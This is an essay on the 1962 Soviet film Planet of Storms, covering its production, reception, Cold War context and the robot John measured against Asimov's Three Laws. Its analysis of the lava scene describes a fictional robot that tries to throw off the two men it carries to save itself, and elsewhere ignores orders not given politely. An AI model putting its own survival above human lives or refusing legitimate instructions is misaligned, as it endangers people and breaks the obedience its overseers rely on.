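# The robot John in the Soviet film Planet of Storms (1962)

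## What is Planet of Storms, and how was it made?

Planet of Storms (*Planeta bur*) is a 1962 Soviet science fiction film about the first human landing on Venus. Pavel Klushantsev directed it at a Leningrad studio that otherwise made popular science and teaching films, and he wrote the script with the novelist Aleksandr Kazantsev. The expedition includes John, a large humanoid robot invented by Allan Kern, a Western scientist whom most writers on the film identify as American. John rescues two men but later, while carrying them through lava, tries to throw them off to save itself. This behavior invites comparison with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require his fictional robots to avoid harming humans, obey them and protect themselves, in that order of priority. American audiences mostly saw the film in two versions that the producer Roger Corman commissioned in the 1960s.

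Three Soviet ships, Vega, Sirius and Capella, are nearing Venus. Just as a news bulletin finishes reporting that all is well with the crews, a meteoroid destroys Capella. A replacement would take two months to arrive, so the others decide to land without it. Kern, John and the Soviet cosmonaut Ivan Shcherba go down first, get into trouble beside a swamp and lose radio contact. Masha Ivanova, the only woman on the expedition, stays alone in orbit. The three men of Sirius, led by Ilya Vershinin, land elsewhere and set out in a hovercar to find the missing party. They fight off a carnivorous plant, take blood from the tail of a huge sauropod, and escape a flying reptile by sinking their vehicle in a lake, where they find a drowned city and a carving of the same reptile's head. Masha, who can no longer reach anyone by radio, considers landing to search for them, which would use up the fuel for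 the journey home. The hovercar reaches Kern and Shcherba in time to rescue them from a lava flow, and all five men take off in Sirius just before the ground gives way. They learn that Masha has obeyed orders and stayed in orbit. Shortly before the launch, a stone that the young cosmonaut Alyosha picked up in the lake breaks open to reveal a human face. In the last shot, a pool of water reflects a woman watching the ship climb. Franciscon, in *Planeta Bur (1961)*, interprets her posture as reverence towards departing gods.

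### Klushantsev and the Leningrad studio

Klushantsev (1910–1999) trained as a cameraman and specialised in combined filming, the Soviet studios' term for special effects. He worked for Lennauchfilm, which dated from 1933 and which he called the poorest film studio in the USSR. It made newsreels, training films and documentaries to support mass literacy and technical education, and it kept working through the wartime siege of Leningrad. According to Franciscon, it was also the country's main studio for underwater filming. This experience was useful for Planet of Storms, because part of the story takes place at the bottom of a lake.

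His methods suited a poor studio with patient staff. For the short film *Meteorites* (1947), he and his colleague Anatoly Lavrentyev coated model planets with luminous paint, lit them with ultraviolet lamps in a dark room and photographed them one frame at a time. The camera stood on a wooden sledge, which they pushed forward a few millimetres per frame with a car jack. Klushantsev describes this setup in his memoir, *Away from the Big Roads*, a long extract of which appears in Orphans in Space's *Pavel Klushantsev films* (2021). After *Meteorites* won a diploma at Venice, officials in Moscow began to accept astronomy as a subject for the studio. Lavrentyev later worked on the effects for Planet of Storms.

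*Road to the Stars* (1957) was the film that led most directly to *Planet of Storms*. Its first part explains the ideas of the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who is played by an actor. The second part shows a human spaceflight, a space station and a Moon landing as though they had already happened. According to Kaminskij's *The Voices of the Cosmos*, officials had tried to get Klushantsev to make a film about increasing beet yields instead. He persisted, and spent a year and a half on the script and another year and a half on production.

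Ryabchikova's *Road to the Stars* reconstructs that production from Leningrad archives. Klushantsev hired engineers to design his spacecraft before anyone built a model. The chief consultant, Mikhail Tikhonravov, was also working on Sputnik, which was secret, so he could tell Klushantsev nothing about it. To show a man walking up a cabin wall and across the ceiling, the crew fixed the camera to one end of a five-metre drum, stood the actor at the other and turned the drum while he stepped in place. The film came out a month after Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, which brought it far more attention than a film for the Tsiolkovsky centenary would otherwise have received.

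At a public discussion that November, an audience member praised the effects but found the director still timid with actors and plot. Klushantsev blamed the history of his trade, which had grown out of filmed lectures. He also complained that people thought science dull beside "a hunt for tigers or unlucky love". Planet of Storms, with its professional cast and monsters, goes a long way towards that kind of adventure story.

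Klushantsev would have preferred to make a different feature. In an interview for *American Cinematographer* (1994), he told Lynn Barker and the Hollywood effects artist Robert Skotak about *The Moonstone*, an earlier, unproduced screenplay in which American, Soviet and German teams secretly prepare flights to the Moon and find out about one another.

### The novella and the script

Kazantsev believed many of the ideas in his science fiction. He maintained that visitors from space had caused the Tunguska explosion, which flattened a vast area of Siberian forest in 1908. His novella *Planet of Storms* follows an international expedition to Venus and argues that travellers from other worlds once reached both Venus and Earth. The film keeps much of this argument. The cosmonauts suggest that Martians short of water settled on Venus, and they cite a Saharan rock painting, an iron pillar in India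 and Atlantis as evidence of similar visits to Earth. Kern objects that none of this is proof. Franciscon points out that Erich von Däniken used the same examples in his 1968 bestseller on ancient astronauts.

Sources disagree on the date of the novella. Kaminskij gives 1957, the year Stanisław Lem's Venus novel *The Astronauts* came out in Russian. Franciscon gives 1959 and adds that Kazantsev first called the story *Grandchildren of Mars*. A first printing would settle the date. Without one, 1959 is the better choice, because Franciscon connects it to a specific earlier title while Kaminskij mentions 1957 only in passing.

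Klushantsev and Kazantsev reduced the American party to Kern and his robot and, in Kaminskij's view, removed as much ideology as they could to make room for spectacle and sound. Harvard Film Archive's *Planet of Storms* (2006) still criticizes the film's "party-line dialogue". Franciscon found only one such speech in the film, in which Vershinin promises before landing to justify the trust of the Communist Party and the Soviet people. Franciscon adds that an American film would have had a similar speech with the president in place of the party.

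Throughout the film the cosmonauts hear a distant female voice. Many Soviet viewers recognised the voice of Yma Sumac, a Peruvian singer with a range of more than four octaves who had toured the USSR. The studio could not have afforded to hire her. Instead, Vyacheslav Meshcherin, who led an ensemble of electronic instruments in Moscow, cut phrases out of radio recordings of her singing and combined them with a theremin, an instrument that the player controls by moving the hands near two antennas.

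### Why Venus could still have dinosaurs

In 1962 nobody had seen the surface of Venus, because unbroken cloud hides it. Writers filled the gap with a nineteenth-century theory that the planets nearer the Sun had formed later and were still cooling. In that theory, Mars was old and dying, as in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, and Venus was a younger Earth. In 1918 the Swedish chemist and Nobel laureate Svante Arrhenius suggested that Venus might have the landscape and life of the Carboniferous, the age of the great coal swamps. Isaac Asimov still gave Venus oceans full of living things in a 1954 novel.

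Klushantsev and Kazantsev chose dinosaurs over the giant amphibians and arthropods of the earlier Carboniferous period, and Franciscon supposes that they thought dinosaurs more interesting to watch. The palaeontologist Konstantin Flerov, who also painted prehistoric animals, advised them, and the models visibly draw on the work of the American illustrator Charles R. Knight. The zoology is still loose, since the fin-backed reptiles in the swamp resemble *Dimetrodon*, which died out well before the first dinosaurs. Another adviser, A. Markov, was almost certainly the Pulkovo Observatory astronomer who had checked the science of *Road to the Stars*.

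Some scientists already expected Venus to be much more hostile than a swamp. In the film, Kern shares their pessimism and has predicted a dead planet, but he turns out to be wrong. No spacecraft had yet returned data from Venus that could settle the question. The Soviet probe Venera 1 launched in February 1961 but lost contact with Earth on the way.

In December 1962, months after the film's premiere, the American probe Mariner 2 flew past Venus, and its readings indicated a surface hot enough to melt lead. Venera 3 struck the planet in 1966 without returning any data from it. In 1967 Venera 4 sent back measurements from inside the atmosphere, which proved to be almost entirely carbon dioxide. The atmospheric pressure at the surface is about 93 times that on Earth, roughly the pressure a kilometre deep in the sea. After these findings, filmmakers could no longer cite science to justify putting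 dinosaurs on Venus.

### The man inside John

John is a costume worn by Boris Prudkovsky, a wrestler who became Soviet freestyle champion in 1964. The design is usually said to come from an armoured diving suit of cast aluminium that the American inventor Chester Macduffee produced in 1911. This makes sense, because an armoured diving suit and a walking metal robot costume both have to enclose a person in a rigid shell and still let the arms and legs bend. Klushantsev's version had more than 42 points of articulation at the body's main joints, which made it one of the most complicated robot costumes of its time. Wearing it probably took strength more than acting experience, which may be why the part went to a wrestler.

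Franciscon instead traces John's design to Robby, the robot in the American film *Forbidden Planet* (1956), based only on their appearance. He also compares John with the robot in the television series *Lost in Space*, but that series began in 1965, too late to have influenced the film. Both explanations could be true, since Klushantsev could have taken the joints from a diving suit and the general idea of a bulky mechanical companion from Hollywood. However, the link to the Macduffee suit is only reported, and confirming it would take a workshop drawing or a note by Klushantsev.

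### Release, reception and rediscovery

Kaminskij dates the premiere to 14 April 1962, as part of the celebrations for the first anniversary of Yuri Gagarin's flight. Franciscon puts the release in late 1961, and the Harvard archive also lists the film under that year. The April date is more credible because Kaminskij gives a specific day and occasion. Franciscon also misdates Venera 1, which he describes as still awaiting launch at the end of 1961, ten months after it had left. The studio may have finished the film in 1961, which would explain the earlier date.

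Planet of Storms drew 20 million viewers in its first year, according to Fedorov (2021). His *Soviet science fiction movies in the mirror of film criticism* calls the film a great success with the public at a time when Gagarin had made space stories popular, especially among the young. By his figures, *Amphibian Man*, a romance from the same year about a young man with gills, drew 65.5 million viewers, and the submarine thriller *Mystery of Two Oceans* drew 31.2 million in 1957. Planet of Storms was a solid hit for the genre and an extraordinary one for a studio that made teaching films. Distributors in 28 countries bought it.

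The official response was cooler and centred on Masha. Ekaterina Furtseva, the Soviet minister of culture, attended the Moscow premiere and objected that a Soviet woman cosmonaut "has no right to cry in the cosmos". Critics in the Soviet press also disliked the character. The complaint had some basis, since the script makes the only woman on the expedition the person whose nerves endanger it. Franciscon reads her more kindly, because she eventually masters her panic and her decision to stay in orbit saves everyone.

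Klushantsev never made another feature of this kind, and Kaminskij connects that directly with the minister's displeasure. The connection is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Furtseva's remark comes from Klushantsev himself, in a television interview 35 years later, and he had other troubles with authority. In the late 1940s he had been labelled a "cosmopolitan", which was dangerous at the time and held back his promotion to larger films. Kaminskij also mentions repeated quarrels with the heads of the studio. Klushantsev's career continued after *Planet of Storms*. He directed *Luna* (1965) and *Mars* (1968), which mix popular science with imagined scenes of settlement, received the title of Merited Artist of Russia in 1970 and made films until 1972. Lennauchfilm existed to make popular science, so a feature with actors and dinosaurs was already an exception there. Furtseva's objection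 may well have ensured that nobody there made another, but it can hardly be the whole reason.

By the end of the Soviet period, few people in Russian cinema remembered Klushantsev. When George Lucas visited Moscow in the early 1990s and asked to meet him, his hosts did not know the name. Skotak, who had won Academy Awards for his effects on films such as *Aliens*, wrote to Klushantsev with detailed questions about his techniques, and Klushantsev replied with his working papers. Skotak then travelled to Russia, and the interviews that he and Barker published in 1994 made Russian broadcasters curious. Russian television showed a retrospective in 1997, and Klushantsev, then in his late eighties, provided the commentary. He died two years later. The Danish documentary *The Star Dreamer* followed in 2002, and a St Petersburg press published his memoir in 2015.

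## What does John do, and does it break Asimov's laws?

In its five main episodes in Planet of Storms, John plans the landing, pulls down a tree to make a bridge, quarrels with a cosmonaut over good manners and gives medicine to two feverish men. Finally it carries the same men into a lava flow and tries to throw them off. The fullest scene-by-scene account in English is Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *A slice of Soviet-era sci-fi cinema*. *Planeta Bur (Planet of the Storms) (1962)*, part of Polster and Ross's catalogue of mathematics in films, gives a few lines of dialogue with exact timings. Other viewers mostly paraphrase John's dialogue. They agree on the outline but differ on several details, including why John turns on its passengers.

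### The landing plan

When the meteoroid destroys Capella, the expedition loses a third of its crew and equipment. Shcherba presses Kern to switch John on, and the robot calculates a new plan. Masha should stay in orbit aboard Vega while everyone else lands. John should go down with the men but remain on Venus when they leave. According to Franciscon, the craft that returns the party to orbit holds only five people, which is the number of men who land. John also reasons that it is "dead and the heaviest", so leaving it behind would make the take-off easier.

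Polster and Ross place this scene 7 minutes and 50 seconds into the film and quote the comment on John's reasoning as "Mathematics is ruthless". Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek translates the line as "mathematics is pitiless" and attributes it to Kern, who accepts the plan reluctantly because he is fond of his machine. Masha thinks the plan is rotten but agrees to do her part. Nobody who describes the scene mentions John objecting or hesitating.

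One viewer's notes, *Планета Бурь (1962)*, give different numbers: three to land, including John, and six to stay. This cannot be right, because the two remaining ships carry only six people and a robot. The error is a reason for some caution about the notes where they differ from other accounts of later scenes.

### John at work on Venus

The men take John apart for the descent and have to reassemble it beside the swamp. They are fitting the last pieces when human-sized reptiles attack, and Shcherba drives them off with his pistol. John's first real task is to bridge a wide ravine, which Kern orders it to do. John uses its tow cable to bring a giant tree down across the gap. Kern also asks for music to march to, and John picks a dance-band tune. SF Encyclopedia's *Planeta Bur* cites the dance music as proof that American cinema had no monopoly on funny robots.

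Much of the comedy comes from John's insistence on courtesy. *‘Planeta Bur’ (1962)*, a review on a University of Sydney site, calls the robot "snooty" because it ignores instructions unless the speaker addresses it politely and by name. *Planeta Bur* (2010), a blog review, describes a scene in which Roman Bobrov, the copilot of Sirius, asks John where its "masters" are. John replies that the constitution outlaws slavery and that it has no masters, and Bobrov has to rephrase the question to get an answer. The review concludes that John is a free-thinking machine and more or less an equal member of the cast, unlike the servant robots of most films.

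Bobrov is in the hovercar searching for the missing men, so he must be speaking by radio. This is probably the conversation that other viewers found merely odd. Franciscon lists a crazy exchange between John and Vershinin among the film's comic moments, while *Планета Бурь (1962)* reports that John is damaged and "talking nonsense". Bobrov and Vershinin could both have taken part, because in Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek Bobrov makes the call and Vershinin then takes the microphone. If it is the same conversation, damage is unlikely to explain John's replies. His first reply is impertinent, but it makes sense as an objection to the word "masters". Once Bobrov rephrases the question, John answers it and then follows a fairly complicated instruction.

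That instruction concerns Kern and Shcherba, who are too ill to help themselves. According to Franciscon, holes in their suits exposed them to the Venusian atmosphere. Polster and Ross report that 36 minutes into the film, Kern praises John as a good mathematician and tells it, "I seem to be losing my mind." Vershinin orders John to break into the first-aid kit and give both men antibiotics. John obeys, but so clumsily that it almost drowns them with the water for the tablets. The men recover. John had been standing watch over them, but none of these accounts describes it treating their fever before Vershinin's order.

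### The lava scene step by step

The crews had seen a red glow on Venus from orbit and wondered whether it was a lighted city, but it turns out to be a volcano. Shcherba, Kern and John are collecting samples of rock, lava and ash when a river of lava cuts off their escape. According to Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek, Kern suggests that the two men ride across on John's shoulders, while according to *Planeta Bur*, both men order the robot to carry them. Either way, John wades into the lava with the men on its back.

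While walking, John picks up a radio message from the hovercar, whose crew expect to arrive soon. About halfway across, with lava around its legs, the robot overheats and slows down. It then starts to get rid of its load. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek quotes "excess weight" and *Планета Бурь (1962)* quotes "drop the cargo", which may be two translations of the same line. John reaches for the men with its claw and injures Kern.

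The men cling on and try to disconnect the circuits that protect the robot. Shcherba breaks the mechanism, which paralyses John, and the robot starts to play the dance tune from the bridge. The men are safe from John but still in danger from the lava, because the robot carrying them can no longer walk. The hovercar picks them up just in time. The lava swallows John, and Kern, who has talked to the robot and treated it like a human being, weeps.

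### Malfunction, self-protection or calculation?

*Planeta Bur* explains John's behavior in two ways. Its plot summary says that the robot "malfunctions", while its notes attribute the behavior to programming for self-preservation. *Планета Бурь (1962)* combines the two, saying that the lava damages John's circuits and John then tries to save itself. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek describes a self-preservation mechanism that the heat triggers. Franciscon also begins with failing circuits, but then describes John as a creation rebelling against its maker, which decides by cold logic to throw the men into the lava.

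The heat clearly affects John, but malfunction alone doesn't explain well what it does next. A robot with damaged circuits might stop, fall over or walk in the wrong direction, whereas John identifies a real problem, the weight on its shoulders, and acts effectively to solve it. The burst of dance music looks more like a fault, but it begins while Shcherba is pulling at the machinery, so he may have caused it.

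Choosing between self-protection and calculation is harder. The phrases "excess weight" and "drop the cargo" fit both, since a machine instructed to protect itself would still have to work out how. Two details in Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek favor a built-in self-protection mechanism. First, the men try to reach the self-protection circuits, so they evidently know that John has them. Second, John has already heard that the hovercar is close, and a robot comparing everyone's chances would have had some reason to hold on a little longer. Most likely, overheating triggers a self-protection mechanism, and John then calculates what to shed. This conclusion rests on fragments of dialogue, and a full transcript could change it, particularly if John explains its actions.

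John shows no sign of being torn. It carries the men and then tries to throw them off, and nobody who describes the scene mentions a pause or a warning in between. Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek compares this to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), released six years after Planet of Storms.

The lava scene resembles the landing plan, although none of these reviewers proposes this interpretation. In both, John finds the load too heavy for an escape from danger. In orbit it proposes discarding itself so that the men can take off from Venus, while in the lava it tries to discard the men so that it can walk out. At the end of the film, the crew similarly abandon their samples to lighten Sirius for an emergency launch. On this reading, Kern accepts the calculation that requires sacrificing his robot, then nearly dies because of a similar one.

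This works well as a pattern in the plot but less well as an explanation of John's conduct, because John values itself differently in the two scenes. It counts itself as dead, and therefore expendable, in the landing plan, but puts its own survival above two human lives in the lava, even though the plan is still to leave it on Venus. If John had reasoned consistently from the landing plan, it would have carried the men as far as it could. The change is another reason to think that a separate self-protection mechanism has taken over.

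### Testing John against the Three Laws

Asimov first stated the Three Laws explicitly in "Runaround", a short story that *Astounding Science Fiction* published in March 1942. They are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, as long as this does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

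The order of the laws matters as much as their content. Most designers would want a robot that is safe, obedient and durable, and the order determines which of these takes priority when a robot cannot be all three.

The landing plan is compatible with the laws, because John gives up its own existence for humans who have asked for its help. But the plan does not show that John follows the laws, since a calculator with no rules about human safety would also leave the heaviest object behind if asked to get five men off a planet. Pulling down the tree is even weaker evidence. John obeys Kern, as the Second Law requires, but the task involves no conflict between obedience, human safety and the robot's survival.

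John's rule about politeness breaks the Second Law, which makes no exception for rude orders. It may also conflict with the First, since Bobrov is asking about two men who urgently need treatment and John delays him by raising a point of constitutional law. In the medicine scene, John obeys Vershinin, but under the First Law it should not have needed an order. Kern had told it that he seemed to be losing his mind, presumably before the treatment, and the antibiotics were in the first-aid kit. But a robot can act only on what it knows, and John may not have recognised the fever or known what would cure it.

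Only the lava scene brings all three laws into conflict, so it is the only real test of their ranking. At first John follows that ranking, walking into the lava under orders and putting obedience and the men's safety ahead of its own. Once it overheats, it stops obeying and tries to do something that would kill both men, in effect moving the Third Law from last place to first.

Coleman (2019), in *Planet of Storms aka Planeta Burg*, nevertheless calls John "the rare embodiment of Asimov's benign Laws of Robotics". He cites the felled tree, a climb (left out of other summaries) through dangerous mountain passages, and John braving the lava "to save his human masters". This description is fair until the middle of the lava flow, when John tries to throw the same men off. Coleman does not mention this, or that the robot denies having masters.

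*Planeta Bur* uses the second half of the lava scene to argue the opposite, that unlike Asimov's robots, John is quite willing to kill a crewmate to survive. *‘Planeta Bur’ (1962)* agrees that John is useful but says it "fails the Laws of Robotics" in the end. These two reviews make the better case, because one would expect John's earlier services from almost any helpful robot, whereas the First Law specifically forbids what it does in the lava.

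### The resemblance to "Runaround"

"Runaround" shares several elements with the lava scene. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that protects their station from the Sun. They send a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool, unaware that the area around the pool is dangerous to it. Donovan gave the order casually, which weakens the Second Law's effect. The manufacturer has also strengthened Speedy's Third Law, because the robot is expensive. Speedy approaches until the order and the danger balance, then circles the pool at that distance, babbling lines from Gilbert and Sullivan.

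The engineers go after Speedy on large, old robots that refuse to move without a human rider. Powell eventually breaks the deadlock by walking out into the deadly heat of the sun. The First Law outranks both forces holding Speedy in place, so the robot recovers and rescues him.

Both stories have men riding robots through deadly heat, a robot whose obedience conflicts with its self-protection, and a malfunctioning machine that produces light entertainment. But Speedy gets stuck between two laws and goes in circles, while John abruptly switches from carrying the men to attacking them. Danger to a human restores Speedy to normal, but John's passengers are in mortal danger throughout and this does not restrain it. The old robots on Mercury also call the engineers "Master", an idea John objects to.

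None of this shows that Kazantsev or Klushantsev knew the story. The reviewers who mention the Three Laws draw the comparison themselves and cite no statement by either man. Franciscon discusses Asimov's novel about Venus but does not connect his robots with John. A Russian edition of *I, Robot*, the collection that includes "Runaround", came out in Moscow in 1964, two years after the film. Either man could have seen an earlier magazine translation or an English copy, but the similarity alone does not show that either did.

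Asimov's idea could also have reached the filmmakers indirectly, through *Forbidden Planet*. Coleman calls its robot, Robby, an "admitted influence" on *Planet of Storms*, though he does not say who admitted it. In one scene Robby's maker orders it to shoot a visitor, and the robot locks up because it cannot harm a human being. Klushantsev could have taken the idea of a robot with conflicting instructions from that scene without reading Asimov. If so, he left out the safeguard that shuts Robby down before it can hurt anyone, since Shcherba has to stop John.

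## Why is the robot an American invention in a Soviet film?

Kern and John have plain English names in a crew with names like Vershinin and Ivanova. When John tells Bobrov that the constitution outlaws slavery, the obvious reference is the Thirteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution. Soviet viewers, who read a good deal about American racism, may have taken the line as a joke at America's expense. Serada, in *What Would Make a Robot Sad?*, calls John an "ideological caricature", a comic defender of capitalism who ends up serving Soviet science. That description suits John's legalistic manner, but the exchange with Bobrov is about freedom rather than money, and for most of the film John works for other people in return only for politeness.

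Georgy Teikh plays Kern, whose companions sometimes call him a mathematician, as Polster and Ross note. In his fever, Kern declares that the laws of mathematics "shall guide the world government". This sounds like satire on technocracy, the belief that experts and calculation should replace politics, especially since he has just said that he is losing his mind. Later he shows the others a photograph of his three sons and refers to them only as numbers one to three. He explains that they were born after the expedition left and have no names yet. "Bad counting, mathematician," a colleague replies. Kern has given his robot a human name while his children still have numbers, which fits a man more at home with machines. But the scene also shows that he has a family and that his companions like him enough to tease him.

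### From an American crew to one technocrat

Klushantsev and Kazantsev took the American robot from Kazantsev's novella, where, according to Kaminskij, a whole American crew travels to Venus as partners in an international mission. The Americans have an accident with John on landing, while the Russians land safely and hurry to them by hovercraft. Mary, another American, waits alone in orbit. The film keeps the accident and the rescue, but the woman in orbit becomes the Soviet Masha, and the American party shrinks to what Kaminskij calls "a cynical technocrat and his robot".

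A smaller cast would have suited a poor studio, though neither filmmaker is on record giving that reason. The change left the film open to the culture minister's complaint about a Soviet woman crying in space, which could not have applied to an American Mary.

The film's treatment of ancient visitors supports Kaminskij's view that Klushantsev played down ideology. The novella introduces the theory of such visitors through Friedrich Engels's *Dialectics of Nature*, while the cosmonauts in the film argue from ancient objects and legends. A comparison with *The Sky Is Calling*, a Soviet space film from 1959, also supports his view. In that film, an American crew learns of Soviet plans to fly to Mars and sets off first, despite a warning about meteorites. The Americans stray towards the Sun, and the Soviet crew uses up its fuel to save them. A cosmonaut then dies bringing more fuel to both crews,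 and the film ends with a red flag and a grateful American public. *Planet of Storms* has no such race. Kern belongs to the expedition from the start, and its members share the same dangers.

Kern fits Kaminskij's argument less well. A full American crew could have included several kinds of people, but in the film one sceptical man and his robot have to represent all Americans. Cutting the American party probably made the story less political overall, but it also made Kern, the only Westerner left, more of a stock character.

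### Swing from the robot's loudspeaker

John's nationality gave the composer Aleksandr Chernov, who taught and promoted jazz in Leningrad, a convenient excuse to include jazz in the film. Kaminskij describes Chernov as "smuggling" in a lively swing number through the robot's loudspeaker, where it was ideologically correct because the robot was American. Soviet officials had campaigned against jazz in the late 1940s, and the excuse was still useful in 1962, although the pressure had eased.

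Franciscon identifies jazz as the theme of both John and the Soviet cosmonaut Shcherba, so the music is hard to hear as a sign of Western decadence. The title song, also by Chernov, is in a more traditional popular style, and its words change to suit the scene. It became a hit for the singer and actor Vladimir Troshin.

### A warning about Western automation?

Franciscon's first explanation for why John is American is that the robot helps to characterise Kern. He describes Kern as a sceptic who has a low opinion of people, seems to prefer machines, and is nearly destroyed by one. He then asks whether the film might be criticising the use of robots in Western industry and its consequences for workers.

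The subject was topical, since General Motors had put the first industrial robot, Unimate, to work in 1961. Soviet journalists had made the argument before. In January 1950 *Time* magazine put the Harvard Mark III computer on its cover with the question "Can Man Build a Superman?" That May, Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, responded with an article that mocked the American fascination with "thinking machines". He also mocked the capitalist's "sweet dream" of replacing class-conscious workers, and soldiers who might refuse to fight, with obedient robots. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes this in an essay that Strategic Study India (2015) republished.

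John is an odd choice to illustrate that dream, because it ignores rude orders and denies having masters. It takes nobody's job on Venus, and the people it endangers are its inventor and a fellow explorer. If depending on John is a mistake, Kern shares it with the Soviet crew members Shcherba and Vershinin, who both turn to the robot for help.

Kern weeps for a machine that has just tried to kill him, which could show how far his attachment has gone wrong. But viewers also have reasons to be sorry, because John has some of the film's best jokes and carries out two successful rescues. His likeability makes it harder to read the film as a straightforward warning about robots.

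Franciscon's broader interpretation of the film works better. He sees it as a parable based on official ideas about capitalism and socialism, in which all help comes from cosmonauts who risk themselves for their friends, including the American. In the lava, John tries to get rid of its passengers while the hovercar crew comes to fetch them, a contrast that favors Soviet comradeship over American machinery. But not all the help comes from the cosmonauts, because John gave the men their medicine.

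He also suggests that an American robot was realistic, and quietly criticized Soviet science by implying that the artificial intelligence aboard a Soviet rocket had to come from the Americans. In his account, full employment policy, bureaucracy and rigid central planning prevented practical research on industrial robots in the USSR. This may explain why Soviet industry lagged, but not why a fictional humanoid had to be foreign. Gateway to Russia's *What were the first Soviet robots like?* reports that Vadim Matskevich, a schoolboy from the Rostov region, built the first Soviet android in 1936. His machine was a long way from a factory robot or from John, but it shows that people in the USSR could imagine a humanoid robot of their own.

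The Soviet state wanted automation as well. According to Babintseva's *Rules of creative thinking*, educators and policy makers in the 1960s came to define creativity as solving problems in the service of Soviet automation. A state studio was therefore unlikely to condemn automation itself, but it could criticise how capitalists might use it.

### Could a machine think?

Agapov's article appeared at the start of a campaign against cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded in 1948. In the early 1950s Soviet critics condemned cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience. The mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov and the military computing specialist Anatoly Kitov published a defence of it in the country's leading philosophy journal in 1955. By 1961 the Communist Party was promising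 its wide use in the new Party programme. The A.V. Club's *Soviet sci-fi* describes cybernetics as so popular among scientists and engineers that it began to look like an alternative to Marxism.

Some Soviet scientists had hopes similar to those in Kern's feverish remark about mathematics and government. During the 1960s the Ukrainian cyberneticist Viktor Glushkov proposed OGAS, a national computer network to help manage the Soviet economy. A Soviet audience could still laugh at Kern's idea as American technocracy.

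In a 1961 lecture, "Automata and Life", the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov argued that if one defines life and thought by what a system does rather than what it is made of, people can in principle build artificial beings that live and think. In an article called "Comrades, Are You Serious?", the literary critic Boris Byalik objected to crediting machines with human thoughts and feelings. Sobolev replied with "Yes, Quite Serious!"

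Many Soviet researchers were more cautious than Kolmogorov. In *知能は社会のなかにある* ("Intelligence lies within society"), an interview with Nakai and Ebi, the historian Olessia Kirtchik says that they used much the same mathematics as their Western colleagues but were wary of comparing the brain to a computer. They saw machines as tools to assist human thought, which they understood as a product of language and social life. Kirtchik traces this view to Marxism, German philosophy and the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

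John could be used to support either side. It calls itself dead when it plans the landing, and Byalik would presumably have agreed, but it has a personality and claims the freedom of a citizen. Kern treats it as a person, and the lava scene gives him reason to regret this. That ending is closer to the cautious view. But Kirtchik's research community took shape mostly after the film, and the first Soviet institute for artificial intelligence dates only from the 1970s, so her account helps to explain the climate of the time more than it explains the script.

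### Who should control the spacecraft?

In the film, the American relies on an intelligent machine and a Soviet cosmonaut has to stop it with his hands. But in the actual space programs of 1961, Soviet designers relied more on automatic control than American designers did. Gerovitch, in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*, compares the control panels of the two countries' first crewed spacecraft. The American Mercury had 56 switches and 76 indicators, while the Soviet Vostok had 4 switches and 35 indicators. In an emergency, the only things a Vostok cosmonaut could do by hand were turn the ship to the right position and fire the rocket for descent.

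The Vostok designer Konstantin Feoktistov told the cosmonauts that automatic systems would do all the work, to avoid human error. Days before Gagarin's flight, Khrushchev asked how a man's mind would hold up in orbit. The designers blocked the manual controls with a digital lock and put the combination in a sealed envelope on board, for Gagarin to open if he needed it. Many cosmonauts resented this approach, and one called it "the domination of automata". General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran their training, wrote in his diary in 1968 that over-automation had delayed the Soyuz spacecraft and helped the Americans pull ahead.

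Some Soviet designers considered automation a Soviet strength. One remarked that Americans "rely on the human being" while the Soviets installed heavy automatic equipment in triplicate. Gerovitch warns against treating such remarks as evidence of fixed national styles, because Soviet engineers disagreed among themselves. For example, Mikhail Tikhonravov, the chief consultant on Klushantsev's *Road to the Stars*, wanted fully manual controls for Vostok.

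Planet of Storms contains support for both sides of this dispute. John's failure supports the cosmonauts, since a man has to override the machine to survive. Masha's panic is closer to what the designers feared, although she eventually controls herself without a lock. The filmmakers may not have intended any of this, since much of the argument took place in private. Given the dispute, though, the film's contrast between an American who trusts machines and a Soviet who distrusts them cannot simply reflect the two space programs.

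### Dangerous robots at home and abroad

Soviet fiction had associated robots with foreign capitalists long before John. The word "robot" came from Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920), which reached Soviet readers in 1924. Feletto (2024), in *Robot e rabotnik*, traces the word's first appearances in Soviet stories to between 1928 and 1935. In the 1935 film *Loss of Sensation*, the engineer Jim Ripple builds machines to make workers' lives easier. According to Gateway to Russia's *8 Soviet movies about robots that you can watch for free online*, capitalists first want to replace people with the machines, then turn them into a squad to kill protesters. The film also inspired the young Matskevich to build his android.

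Anatoly Dneprov's short story "Crabs on the Island" (1958) follows a similar pattern. Cookling, an engineer with a Western name and a military purpose, releases a crab-shaped machine on an uninhabited island. It builds copies of itself out of metal, and the copies fight each other for more. Cookling hopes this competition will produce a better weapon. When the metal runs out, the largest crab kills him for the metal in his teeth. Kern's robot also endangers him, although he designed it as a helper.

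Arkady and Boris Strugatsky set "Spontaneous Reflex" in a Soviet research institute. Its robot, Urm (short for "universal working machine"), gets bored, leaves its room to explore, and causes damage and alarm until its makers manage to switch it off. The danger comes from the way Urm works, as it does with John, and not from misuse by a capitalist or general. Urm therefore resembles John more than the crabs do, despite being Soviet. The story came out in a popular science magazine in 1958, according to Стрела времени's *Советская фантастика* (2020), a collection that reprints it.

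The same collection opens with "From Outside", another Strugatsky story of 1958, in which spider-like machines from space carry off cars, cows and sheep near an archaeological dig in Tajikistan. They also seize the archaeologist Stronsky, but leave him free after examining him. At first he dismisses the idea of intelligent machines as nonsense, but then he notices that the machines distinguish people from animals, calls this humane and decides to fly away with them.

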